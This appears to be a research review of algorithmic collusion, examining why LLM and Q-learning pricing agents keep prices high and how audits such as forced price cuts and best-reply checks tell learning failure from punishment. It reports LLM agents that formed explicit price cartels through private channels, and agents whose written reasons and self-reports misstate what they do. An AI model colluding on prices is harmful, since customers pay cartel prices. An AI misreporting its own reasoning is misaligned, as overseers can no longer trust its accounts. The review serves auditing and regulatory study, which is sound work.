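Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model saw both partners' records before each choice. They ran the test 30 times with GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. All three tended to settle on one partner in the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. An upper confidence bound algorithm, which gives a bonus to options it has tried less, kept trying both and mostly settled on the better partner.

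Some of these mistakes are excusable, because even after 25 trials of each partner, the worse one would be ahead about a fifth of the time. The agents are at fault for stopping their trials so early. Suppose an agent tries each partner once and from then on picks the one with the better record. In one run in five, the better partner gets its first question wrong and the other gets its first one right. The better partner's record then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the agent never calls on the better partner again. A Q-learner's estimate for a price it has stopped trying gets stuck in the same way. Choi and colleagues construct an example in which they prove that this kind of agent's expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

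Other tasks give similar results. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that explore first and exploit later beat language models on every task and at every budget. When the task was to find the highest point of a landscape, models often found a local peak early and spent most of their remaining tries around it. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) had agents choose which candidates to measure when measurements were noisy. In one check, for every combination of model and condition, agents used at least 74.8% of their measurements on candidates they had already tested, compared with 24% for a simple guessing rule.

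These agents keep returning to what they already know. This differs from over-pruning, in which the traders that Dou and colleagues simulated dropped good actions after bad luck. Small models may even repeat an action that has just failed, whereas a Q-learner would lower its estimate of that action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces these repeats to the wording of the failed tool call, which is still in the model's context. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure made a repeat about half a million times less likely on average, and exact repeats stopped.

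The strength of such habits varies by model. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a Qwen model became much less likely to change its search strategy after two dead ends, while other models showed a smaller effect or none.

### What prompting and training change

In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 explored well when the prompt explicitly asked it to, and models without that instruction often committed early to a worse option. In other experiments, however, instructions had little effect. In *Explore or Confirm?*, one prompt change shifted the share of repeated measurements by less than 1.1 percentage points in five of six cases.

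Choi and colleagues also told agents to balance exploration and exploitation, and in one experiment the agents did worse than random choice. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B held different passages of text, and each had to find a partner with the evidence for a question. The useful partner kept changing, so agents had to judge partners by their current answers rather than their past record to beat random choice. The agents stuck to a favourite when none was justified, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how well they would test options that stay the same. In another experiment, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may well have been the best of the three small models available, but GPT-5 consulted the other two only three times in total, which was too few to establish that.

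Training improves models' scores more than their exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that both supervised training and reinforcement learning improved results in repeated choice tasks, and its analysis of the models' choices linked the gains to more sophisticated exploitation. Such a model could do well in a stable task but miss a price that becomes profitable only after a rival changes its behavior.

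*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the meanings a model attaches to its options bias which ones it explores. Two sellers that use the same model and the same product description could therefore neglect the same option without seeing each other's results. Size helped up to a point. Models with 8 billion parameters explored too little, but one with 14 billion did about as well as one with 32 billion.

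### Price wars that agents expect

The main evidence for strategic reasoning comes from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), which placed two GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote to itself in the previous round. The prompt gave maximising long-run profit as the goal and did not mention collusion, the demand formula or the kind of rival the agent faced.

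The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In the cautious prompt, they told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the exploratory prompt, they suggested risky options for gathering data and pointed out that undercutting usually increases sales. Prices ended above the Nash level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the exploratory prompt, a price index of about 0.48. With the cautious prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

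In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, for a price index of about 0.70, but the profit index was about 0.43. When two sellers charge the same price anywhere between the Nash and monopoly levels, the profit index is at least as high as the price index. Some of these sellers must therefore have charged unequal prices or gone outside that range, so they were not colluding effectively.

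In three runs as the only seller in the market, GPT-4 found prices that earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds after the first hundred. This doesn't rule out poor exploration, because the upper confidence bound sellers in Hansen and colleagues' simulations also find the best price when alone, yet still overprice against a copy of themselves.

To find out why the agents didn't undercut, Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and cleared its other notes. The next price was 0.039 higher on average. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038.

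The content of an agent's notes therefore affects its price, but the measured effect of 0.039 is less than a fifth of the gap between the exploratory prompt's average price and the Nash price. The full effect could be larger, because the test measured one round at a time and a change in one round might influence later rounds.

The agents also tended to follow each other's price cuts. When a rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous round, an agent with the cautious prompt charged about 0.010 less, and one with the exploratory prompt about 0.002 less. Part of the cut carried over into later rounds. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme.

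On average, though, the rival's response looks too weak to make a price cut unprofitable. If both sellers charge 1.70, a seller that cuts to 1.575 for one round gains 0.017. The rival's reaction would then cost that seller about 0.013 over all later rounds with the cautious prompt's figures, and about 0.002 with the exploratory prompt's, so the cut is profitable in both cases. The estimate for the cautious prompt is imprecise, and an average could hide harsher reactions to large cuts. Still, these figures suggest that the agents avoided price cuts because they expected a punishment that mostly would not have followed.

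That would be close to a self-confirming equilibrium in Levine and Fudenberg's original sense, since a language-model agent, unlike a Q-learner, can write down what it expects of its rivals. The agent would then be reasoning strategically, but from expectations it had failed to test. Prices were lower under the prompt that encouraged agents to take risks to gather data, which fits this reading. But that prompt also mentioned undercutting, so either part could explain the difference.

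In another variation, Fish and colleagues told agents using the exploratory prompt to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Agents that weighed future punishment against immediate gain should then have charged less, at least if they discounted the future heavily. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

### Where a shared habit sets the price

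Agents built on the same model often make the same choice even when they have many alternatives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards. Shared habits can therefore lead agents to compete with each other as well as to hold back from competing.

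In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found a clear case in pricing. Lee put four sellers in a version of the 2020 market where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers were inexpensive models from four families (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano), all set to minimum reasoning. They received a shortened form of the cautious prompt, the last 20 rounds of results and their own short notes. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run.

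The final prices and indices below are for markets where all four sellers used the same model. The opening prices and the share of notes mentioning a price war cover all eleven combinations.

| Model | Opening price | Final price | Price index | Profit index | Runs that settled | Notes mentioning a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 | 4% |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 | 26% |
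| DeepSeek | 2.74 on average | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 | 53% |
| GPT | 1.87 on average | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 | 4% |

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. They had no results to learn from and no rival's move to respond to yet, so each group's shared opening price came from the model and the prompt.

Prices then usually fell for about 30 rounds before Claude and Gemini sellers almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Claude sellers cut their own price in the next round only 18% of the time and Gemini sellers 22%. In an all-Claude market at 1.91, each seller earned about 0.19 a round. A seller that cut its price to 1.54 could have earned about 0.29 a round while the others kept their prices unchanged. Many of the recorded undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so a cut that large might have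 met a stronger response. Even so, prices in these markets seem to have stayed up more because sellers rarely changed them than because sellers punished undercutting.

Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the sellers' opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned about 0.034 a round, less than half the Nash profit of 0.08. A seller that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54. Even if its rivals had then competed forever, its profit would have more than doubled, so the threat of renewed competition cannot explain why the sellers stayed at 3.00. The price came from a shared habit, and the sellers settled on it without finding a more profitable one.

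GPT sellers failed differently. In 14 of 20 all-GPT markets, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices. When every seller follows the others, prices can drift regardless of profit. Customers in the 14 high-priced markets paid more than a cartel would have charged, so the negative profit index is not a sign of competitive prices.

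### Who leads and who gains in mixed markets

Using different models did not reliably lower profits. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper mainly about governance rules for language-model sellers, found a similar pattern in two-seller markets, where pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

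The particular models mattered more. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit index of 0.92, while two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.33. With one seller of each model, the index was 0.02, and half the runs ended near the Nash outcome. Lee explains that Gemini starts with the highest price and stops cutting it at a higher level, so its partners also settle on higher prices. The evidence for each combination is limited because none of the seven mixing effects stays significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

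Leading the price upwards did not bring higher profits. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79, but the profit index was 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When all four models competed, the order changed slightly, with Claude a little ahead of DeepSeek.

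Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where followers price just below the leader and take more of the sales. Gemini's behaviour can be explained without any intention to lead, since it opened at the same price in every market and rarely retaliated when a partner later undercut it.

Anthropic also ran pricing experiments with three to eight agents that had identical wholesale costs. When given a private channel, the agents agreed on price floors by the third round. Tangermann similarly reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude formed a price cartel in a vending-machine simulation. The agents coordinated explicitly in both cases, and no learning error is needed to explain their behavior.

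Even without a direct communication channel, the agents in Anthropic's experiment matched each other's prices to the penny using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone do not establish it, because competing sellers with the same product and costs would also charge the same price. If the matched price was high, the agents may have been coordinating strategically, with each copying its rivals so quickly that undercutting gained nothing. But a shared habit could also have produced a high price without strategic coordination.

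### What written reasons can show

Researchers can read a language model's reasoning and also change it to see what happens. When Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about avoiding a price war, prices rose. This does not show that such plans caused most of the high prices in the original runs, where fewer than 0.3% of sentences mentioned price wars. The inserted sentences raised prices less with the cautious prompt, and Fish and colleagues suggest this is because that prompt already inclines agents against price wars without their writing it down. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that part of the cause is missing from the agents' notes.

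The reasons agents write down can also be wrong. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium in which no firm had an incentive to deviate, although a seller could have multiplied its profit by about sixteen in a single round by deviating. DeepSeek sellers described their outcome as tacit collusion both when prices settled near the Nash level and when they settled well above it. The models may have learned this vocabulary from texts about cartels and applied it to any market where prices had stopped moving.

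How often sellers mention price wars also does not track profits across models. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude sellers in 4%, yet all-Claude markets had by far the higher profit index. Lee therefore treats the notes as description, not as evidence of what caused a price.

Asking a model about itself is no more reliable. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it answered no. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated their situation as less aversive after calling a tool named "reset_state", by about 1.4 to 1.5 points for three of the four models. A stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the reason or by offering the agent the profit it said it did not want.

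### How much carries over from Q-learning

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that a broad class of learners ends up near the Nash price in the two-seller version of the market. These learners almost never choose an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. Nisan and Zerah explain that Q-learners can fall outside this class because they take future profits into account, so they can learn to give up an immediate gain that would reduce later profits.

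Sellers can fail the test with or without foresight. Asker and colleagues' simplest sellers ignored the future and still failed. The Gemini sellers at 3.00 also failed. They could see all four prices and their own sales but did not use them to work out what a lower price might earn.

Language-model agents can therefore fall into the same basic trap of keeping a bad price once they stop testing others. There is less evidence of over-pruning, in which bad luck drives agents away from good prices. When Fish and colleagues added small random shocks to demand, prices stayed above the Nash level with both prompts, but this does not show that over-pruning occurred. The small models that repeated failed calls made the opposite error.

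The numbers from Q-learning don't carry over to language models, which have no direct equivalent of the learning rate and start with a set of habits instead of a table of estimates. Language models also settle much faster. In Lee's experiment, most of the runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds, compared with millions for Q-learning.

More capable models may not make the same mistakes. Lee used the cheapest models available with almost no reasoning, and a stronger model might immediately identify a price of 3.00 as far too high. It might also work out how to punish a rival that undercuts it. Better reasoning could therefore remove the learning error and still leave prices high.

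## How can a learning failure be told from a punishment strategy?

Suppose two pricing agents have settled on a high price, and an investigator can run copies of them in a simulated market. To find out why they charge that price, the investigator has to disturb them and record what they do next. Chica and colleagues show that the same high price can come from agents that charge it whatever their rival does, from grim triggers, and from other policies that reward and punish. They prove that agents of the first kind are not in equilibrium unless the price is already the Nash price, whereas grim triggers are in equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. An investigator who has only market prices needs other methods, such as regret audits.

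Reading the agents' tables is of limited help. Calvano and colleagues knew exactly what their agents would do in every situation, but each policy assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 situations, and the policies varied so much between runs that averaging them left no recognisable pattern. They therefore experimented on the agents.

### The forced price cut

In 1,000 runs of the 2020 market, pairs of sellers learned until neither had changed its policy for 100,000 rounds. Their profit index averaged 0.85. The economists then made one seller cut its price for one round to whatever would earn it the most against its rival's current price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the first seller returned to its own policy in the next round.

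The rival usually responded by cutting its price too. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price averaged about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall because the lower profits afterwards outweighed the first-round gain.

Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. They also noted that the first seller kept its price low in the round after the forced cut, even though its rival's last price had been high, so it seemed to expect retaliation. After small forced cuts, both sellers cut their prices further, and the researchers argued that a system mechanically returning to its resting point would not overshoot in this way.

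That argument is weaker for agents that store their estimates in a table. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that Q-learning treats prices as unordered labels. A seller may respond very differently to a rival's price of 1.74 than to 1.78, so even a purely mechanical return could pass through much lower prices.

Prices may also fall because of the agents' starting estimates. Calvano and colleagues set each estimate to what the price would earn against a rival choosing at random. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58. An agent that had learned nothing about a situation would therefore charge about 1.58, and a pair pushed from 1.78 into unfamiliar situations would cut its prices without any learned punishment. This is probably only part of the explanation,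 because the observed prices fell slightly below 1.58 and the starting value makes up only about 3% of an estimate after 20 updates. However, the earliest of those updates also came from rounds in which the rival was choosing almost at random.

Den Boer and colleagues also objected that the published averages could hide runs with different patterns. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since answered this with a 2026 audit that examines each pair separately. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and exploration. The price index averaged 0.67. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or cycle of prices. The pattern is therefore real and very common, but its cause is still disputed.

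### Does patience point to punishment?

Calvano and colleagues gave a second argument that the collusion was genuine. If agents keep prices high only to avoid later punishment, prices should fall when the agents give future profits little weight. In the 2020 simulations, lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit index from over 0.8 to 0.16. The exact Nash price was not among the prices agents could choose, so rounding alone could account for an index of about 0.12. Agents without memory also scored only slightly above 0.12.

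Calvano and colleagues' 2023 simulations fit this argument. Agents that explored at random charged high prices only when they had both memory and patience, and they responded to forced price cuts by cutting their own prices. Memoryless or impatient agents whose prices stayed high because of optimistic starting values did not punish forced cuts. The forced-cut test therefore separates the clearest cases of spurious collusion from the rest.

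However, patient agents also have more to learn. With a discount factor of 0.95, one round's profit makes up only about 5% of the value of keeping a price forever, and the rest depends on an estimate of future profits. An impatient agent can price competitively after learning only current profits, while a patient agent in the same market can estimate current profits correctly and still undervalue a price cut. The fall in prices at low discount factors shows that high prices depend on the agents' estimates of the future, but those estimates may be wrong.

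Changing the discount factor also changes how the agents learn. Calvano and colleagues found that profits rose slightly when they lowered it below 0.35, which the theory of punishment does not predict. They suspect the change made the agents give too much weight to new results. In a market with two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that pairs of agents stopped learning workable punishment schemes as the discount factor approached one, although more patience should make punishment easier to sustain.

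### Price rises set it off too

A seller that raises its price alone lowers its own profit and raises its rival's, so the rival has no reason to discourage the increase. In the 2020 market, each seller earns about 0.322 a round if both charge 1.775. If one moves to the monopoly price, it earns 0.260 and its rival earns 0.396.

The rival responds to a price rise as though it were a price cut. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that both set off price wars. It also found agents that had settled on outcomes worse than Nash and punished departures from them. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same response to a forced price rise, averaged over 80 simulations. In the 2026 audit, after one agent's price was forced up to the monopoly level, the rival cut its own price from about 1.78 to about 1.51, with cuts in 960 of 1,024 pairs.

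In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues call it puzzling that the agents respond to price rises as well as cuts, but maintain that this is still genuine collusion because a grim trigger punishes both. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium. A rule that punishes every departure does not reduce profits as long as nobody departs. The test therefore cannot rule out punishment, but it removes one reason to believe in it. If the agents had responded only to cuts, that would have been good evidence that they had learned to protect a high price.

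### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues built an example in which a forced cut produces the expected pattern although the sellers are not in equilibrium. Each seller can charge only the monopoly price ("high") or the Nash price ("low"), and both normally charge the high one. Their rules are:

- Seller 1 charges the low price only if, in the previous round, it undercut seller 2.
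- Seller 2 charges the low price only if, in the previous round, seller 1 undercut it.

Forcing seller 1 to cut its price gives:

| Round | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | high | high | 0.338 |
| Forced cut | low | high | 0.368 |
| Next round | low | low | 0.223 |
| After that | high | high | 0.338 |

If seller 1 cuts its price, it gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so the cut is unprofitable unless seller 1 discounts the future very heavily. But seller 1 never responds to a cut by seller 2, so seller 2 could charge the low price in every round and earn 0.368 each time, 9% more than it earns now.

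Forcing each seller in turn to depart would have exposed this gap. In general, though, an investigator has to check every way either seller could depart, including departures that last many rounds. Den Boer and colleagues were able to list all 256 combinations of policies because their market had only two prices. With 15 prices, the number of combinations has 530 digits.

In 1,000 simulations of the two-price market, 41% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that meets the standard. Under this rule, a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous round, and the low price otherwise. Another 2.4% ended with grim triggers and 3.6% with permanent low prices, while about 53% reached no equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price in about three quarters of all rounds, so at least two fifths of those high-price rounds came from pairs without a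 working punishment scheme.

Q-learning agents can therefore learn real punishment, at least when there are few prices to choose from. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also describes a Q-learning agent that learned a rule that rewards mutual cooperation and punishes a departure for one round. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but finds that this takes too long to matter to a firm. The working paper calculates that, with a discount factor of 0.95, a firm's earnings after round 165 add less than 0.1% to its discounted profit.

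### A return that was almost bound to happen

Once learning stops, each pair of policies is a fixed rule that determines the sellers' next pair of prices from their last pair. Only 225 pairs are possible, so from any starting point the sellers must eventually repeat one. After that, they either stay at a fixed pair of prices or keep repeating the same cycle, and either outcome is called an attractor.

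Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every pair of policies from all 225 starting points. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same attractor, so these sellers would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 2020, when 92% of their runs returned from every starting point, but they took it as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

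Agents that have learned nothing also often return to their earlier prices after a forced cut. When the audit gave sellers random tables, they returned after 70% of forced cuts, while trained sellers did so after 99%. The sellers with random tables took about 14 rounds to return, compared with about 5 for trained sellers. Trained sellers also usually returned to a higher price.

The audit applied this comparison only to the return, not to the price cut that comes before it. A seller choosing at random from the list would charge 1.70 on average, only about 0.08 below the trained sellers' usual price. After a forced cut, the trained rivals lowered their prices by 0.30 on average. Chance does not explain a fall that large, though the agents' early experience with randomly behaving rivals might. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares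 the reactions themselves with those of untrained agents and uses the difference to detect punishment automatically. It finds more punishment when sellers update their prices at the same time. But the difference shows only that training changed the reaction, and undercutting may still be profitable.

A single attractor does not show that punishment is absent. Two sellers that both follow win-stay, lose-shift return to the high price from every starting point, and with a discount factor of 0.95 neither can gain by departing from it. When there is only one attractor, the return to the high price is not evidence of punishment, so the investigator still has to find out whether a seller can profit by departing.

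Two smaller tests in the audit have similar limits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each agent's responses with the best single-round response to each rival price and found only a weak relationship, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. A grim trigger would score no higher, because it charges the Nash price after every departure, whatever its size. They also wrote two punishment rules by hand and fitted them into the same 225-situation table. Both worked as intended, which shows that the agents had enough memory to punish.

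### Unfamiliar partners

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tested whether agents would use their learned strategies with new partners, as one might expect if each agent had learned a strategy of its own. They exchanged partners between runs, switching exploration off but letting the agents keep learning. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then rose again as the new pairs adapted.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off, to test how well the agents' policies carried over to new partners in a market with 20 possible prices. The original pairs had profit indices between 0.70 and 0.87, but agents matched with partners from other pairs earned about the Nash profit on average, however long they played. The economists explain that each agent had fitted its policy too closely to one partner. Two pairs could settle on the same high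 price but respond to price cuts quite differently, so an agent from one pair could not coordinate with an agent from the other.

The 2026 audit repeated this with 2,000 random matchings. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4% of the new pairs priced below the Nash level. The index was almost the same, 0.138, for agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. These agents would presumably have kept that price if they had started there, but the audit averaged over all 225 starting points, and the new partners did not return to that price from most of them.

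These results show that the coordination depends on the particular pair of agents, but not that it came from a learning failure, because real punishment strategies can also fail against new opponents. If one agent uses a grim trigger to maintain a price of 1.70 and another uses one to maintain 1.80, each will treat the other's normal price as a deviation, and both will soon charge the Nash price permanently.

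An agent can also keep its high price with new partners for non-strategic reasons. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that remembered only their own last price. In some versions of the market, these agents learned to charge high prices and kept charging them with new partners. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, also studied agents that could not respond to their rivals. They learned what Courthoud calls self-punishment, in which an agent makes itself worse off after cutting its price. An investigator who checked only whether the program uses rivals' prices would miss this behaviour. But neither of two such agents can respond to the other's price cut, so high prices between them must still come from a failure to optimise.

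Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained agent with a hand-written grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other seller undercuts it and then punishes permanently. Both sellers started at a cooperative price. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77%) undercut the grim trigger within four rounds and never went back to the cooperative price.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents could not have known that their partner would punish them. Until it undercuts its partner, an agent that remembers only one round cannot tell whether that partner is a grim trigger or never punishes. If the cooperative price in the test was not the agent's own usual price, the agent also started in an unfamiliar situation, where trained agents tend to charge low prices anyway. The test shows that most agents do not hold a high price merely because a new partner does.

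Tests with other scripted partners provide clearer evidence that the agents do not adapt. Against a partner that always charged the monopoly price, the agents' price index averaged 0.22, which corresponds to a price of about 1.57. The most profitable price would have been about 1.66. The agents were neither cooperating with this partner nor taking full advantage of it.

### Does any departure pay?

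The forced cut tests only one departure, in which a seller undercuts once and then returns to its old policy. In the audit, this lost money in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92%. On average the seller gained 0.035 in the first round and lost 0.208 afterwards, in discounted terms. This agrees with the 2020 result.

A seller that meant to profit from undercutting would not go straight back to its old policy. It would choose each later price with the partner's reaction in mind. Although nobody can list every combination of policies with 15 prices, the best reply to one fixed partner is easy to compute. If s is the last pair of prices and r(s) is the price the partner will charge next, the value of the best plan satisfies

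V(s) = maxₚ [ π(p, r(s)) + δV(p, r(s)) ]

where p is the seller's own next price. The first term is the profit from that price, and the second is the discounted value of the situation it leads to. Solving this for all 225 situations gives the most a seller could earn against that partner, including any retaliation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

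The 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues seems to contradict this. It reported that about half of the pairs were in equilibrium at the prices they charged, and that agents gave up only 0.2% of their payoff on average. The audit suggests that the 2020 measure counts the gain from changing one price and then following the old policy. If so, both results can be true, because a plan can combine many small improvements. Across all 225 situations, including those the pairs never reached, the average loss in 2020 was 1.8%. If a plan gained that much in every round, the total at a discount factor of 0.95 would be 0.018/0.05, or 36%.

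The audit also trained every pair for a fixed two million rounds and restarted play every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-round cut lost money in all five, and the best plan gained 10.4% on average. Longer training may thus remove part of the error, but five pairs are too few to say how much.

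A seller could raise its profit by about 10% by permanently undercutting a partner that stayed at 1.775 and never reacted. The actual partners did react, yet the best plan against them gained at least as much. This comparison is rough because many pairs had settled on unequal or alternating prices, which gives the worse-off seller more to gain. Still, the partners' reactions seem to offer little protection against a seller that plans ahead. Some plans may even steer the partner into situations where its policy happens to charge more.

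### How much deterrence is left?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents' response deters "only the deviation no optimizer would choose". That seems right, but the agents in these markets are not optimizers. When a Q-learning agent explores, it usually tries one unusual price and then returns to the price with the highest estimate, which is nearly the same departure as the forced cut. Such a departure loses money in 92% of pairs, so an agent that explored occasionally would mostly learn not to undercut, and the high price would persist.

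The response therefore probably helps keep prices high among agents of this kind. It makes a single cut look unprofitable, so the agents don't learn that a well-planned series of cuts would be profitable. This makes the patient agents a mixed case. Their reaction usually makes a price cut costly, as strategic coordination requires, but they also miss a large profit because they know too little about the situations that follow a cut.

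A Q-learning agent that kept exploring would eventually find the better plan against a partner whose policy was fixed, because its environment would then be stable. In a live market the partner would also be learning, so a plan computed against its old policy would soon be out of date. The 17.5% therefore measures how far the agents are from equilibrium, not how much a cleverer rival would earn.

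Continued learning similarly limits what can be concluded from pairing agents with strangers. In the 2020 experiment, newly paired agents regained much of their coordination in less than a tenth of the original training time, without exploring. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw profits recover when agents kept learning, though they consider the recovery too slow for real markets. Separating two agents shows what each has learned on its own, but it may lower prices only temporarily.

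### Other learners and the trading programs

The audit covers one kind of agent in one market, with one demand formula, 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Its authors think most of the tests would work for neural networks, but the argument about attractors relies on a finite table.

Frick's agents use neural networks to estimate values and set prices, and can charge any price in a range instead of choosing from a list. They reached high prices within about 50,000 rounds. In 36% of tests, the rival's response made a one-round departure unprofitable. In the rest, the departure was profitable, though typically by only hundredths of a percent. Frick treats the 36% as mutual best responses, but a one-round test may not establish that, since most pairs in the audit passed such a test and almost none passed the full one. An investigator could check by freezing one of Frick's agents and training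 a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. If the new agent earned more than the agent it replaced, the old pair was not in equilibrium. If it didn't, the new agent might just have learned badly.

The punishment that Dou and colleagues reported in calm trading markets has not been audited in the same way. Hiding the last price gave good evidence that the traders' reactions matter. But nobody has reported whether a program also punishes a rival that orders too little, or whether the punishment works with an unfamiliar partner. The economists' own checks covered only small changes of strategy, so a larger change might still be profitable. Each program has only 3,100 states, so an investigator could compute the best reply to a frozen partner much as in the pricing market, averaging over the random orders and asset values.

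All of these tests depend on the situations the investigator thinks to try. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) warns that running an algorithm on simulated inputs can reveal little about how it behaves on inputs that arise only after deployment. An investigator can try every situation when there are 225, but there are far too many to try for a commercial program that also reads stock levels, dates and demand forecasts.

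| Test | What the outcomes indicate | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to cut its price for one round | No response from the rival means no punishment. A response that makes the cut costly is consistent with punishment. | A longer departure may still pay, or the other agent may be free to undercut. |
| Force one agent to raise its price | A response only to cuts suggests that the agents protect a high price. The same response to rises suggests a general reaction to anything unfamiliar. | A grim trigger also punishes rises. |
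| Start the pair from every situation | If every start leads to the same prices, their return after a cut is not evidence of punishment. | A forgiving punishment scheme also returns from everywhere. |
| Retrain without memory or patience | Prices that stay high point to a learning failure. Prices that fall suggest that reactions or future profits matter. | The change also makes the learning problem easier and alters the speed of learning. |
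| Check whether the policy uses the rival's price | If neither agent's policy does, directly or indirectly, high prices come from a failure to optimise. | A policy that uses the rival's price may still not punish. |
| Match frozen agents with strangers | A collapse shows that coordination depends on the original pair. | Real punishment schemes can clash, a fixed habit can survive, and further learning can restore high prices. |
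| Match an agent with a scripted punisher | Undercutting shows that the agent does not hold a high price with every cooperative partner. | An agent with a short memory cannot recognise the punisher in advance. |
| Compute the best reply to a frozen partner | No gain for either agent means that the pair is in equilibrium. A large gain means that at least one agent is missing a profitable plan. | The partner would not stay frozen in a live market, and for neural networks the answer is only approximate. |

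## What can an outsider tell from market data alone?

A regulator usually has a record of prices, and perhaps of sales, but no copy of the programs that set the prices. It cannot force a price cut and watch the reaction, which an investigator with access to the agents can do.

An outsider can seldom tell from market data alone why a price is high. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 market, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 are well above the Nash price when both charge 1.70. But if their unit cost were about 1.26, 1.70 would be the Nash price, and they would sell the same quantities. The same data could therefore come from competitors with high costs, sellers that punish undercutting, or sellers that never learned to undercut.

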